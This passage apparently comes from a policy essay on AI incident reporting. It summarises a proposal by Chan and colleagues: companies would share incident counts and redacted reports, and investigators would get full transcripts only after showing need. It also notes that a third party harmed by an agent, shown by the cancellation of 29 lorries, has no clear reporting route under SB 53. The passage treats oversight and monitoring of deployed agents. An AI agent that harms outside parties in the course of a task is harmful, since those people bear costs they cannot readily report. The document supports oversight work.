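Chan and colleagues propose giving each party only the detail and records it needs. Companies could routinely exchange counts and, when a count rises, send a redacted report to others that run the same model. An investigator would get full transcripts only after showing a specific need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. This would be slower than open access, but companies could send the first warning without waiting for the transcripts.

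Such a system must also accept reports from companies like B, which may run no agents and have no contract with the developer. SB 53 requires California to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the cancellation of 29 lorries would not qualify. B would have to complain to C, and without an identifier C would not know which company to contact.
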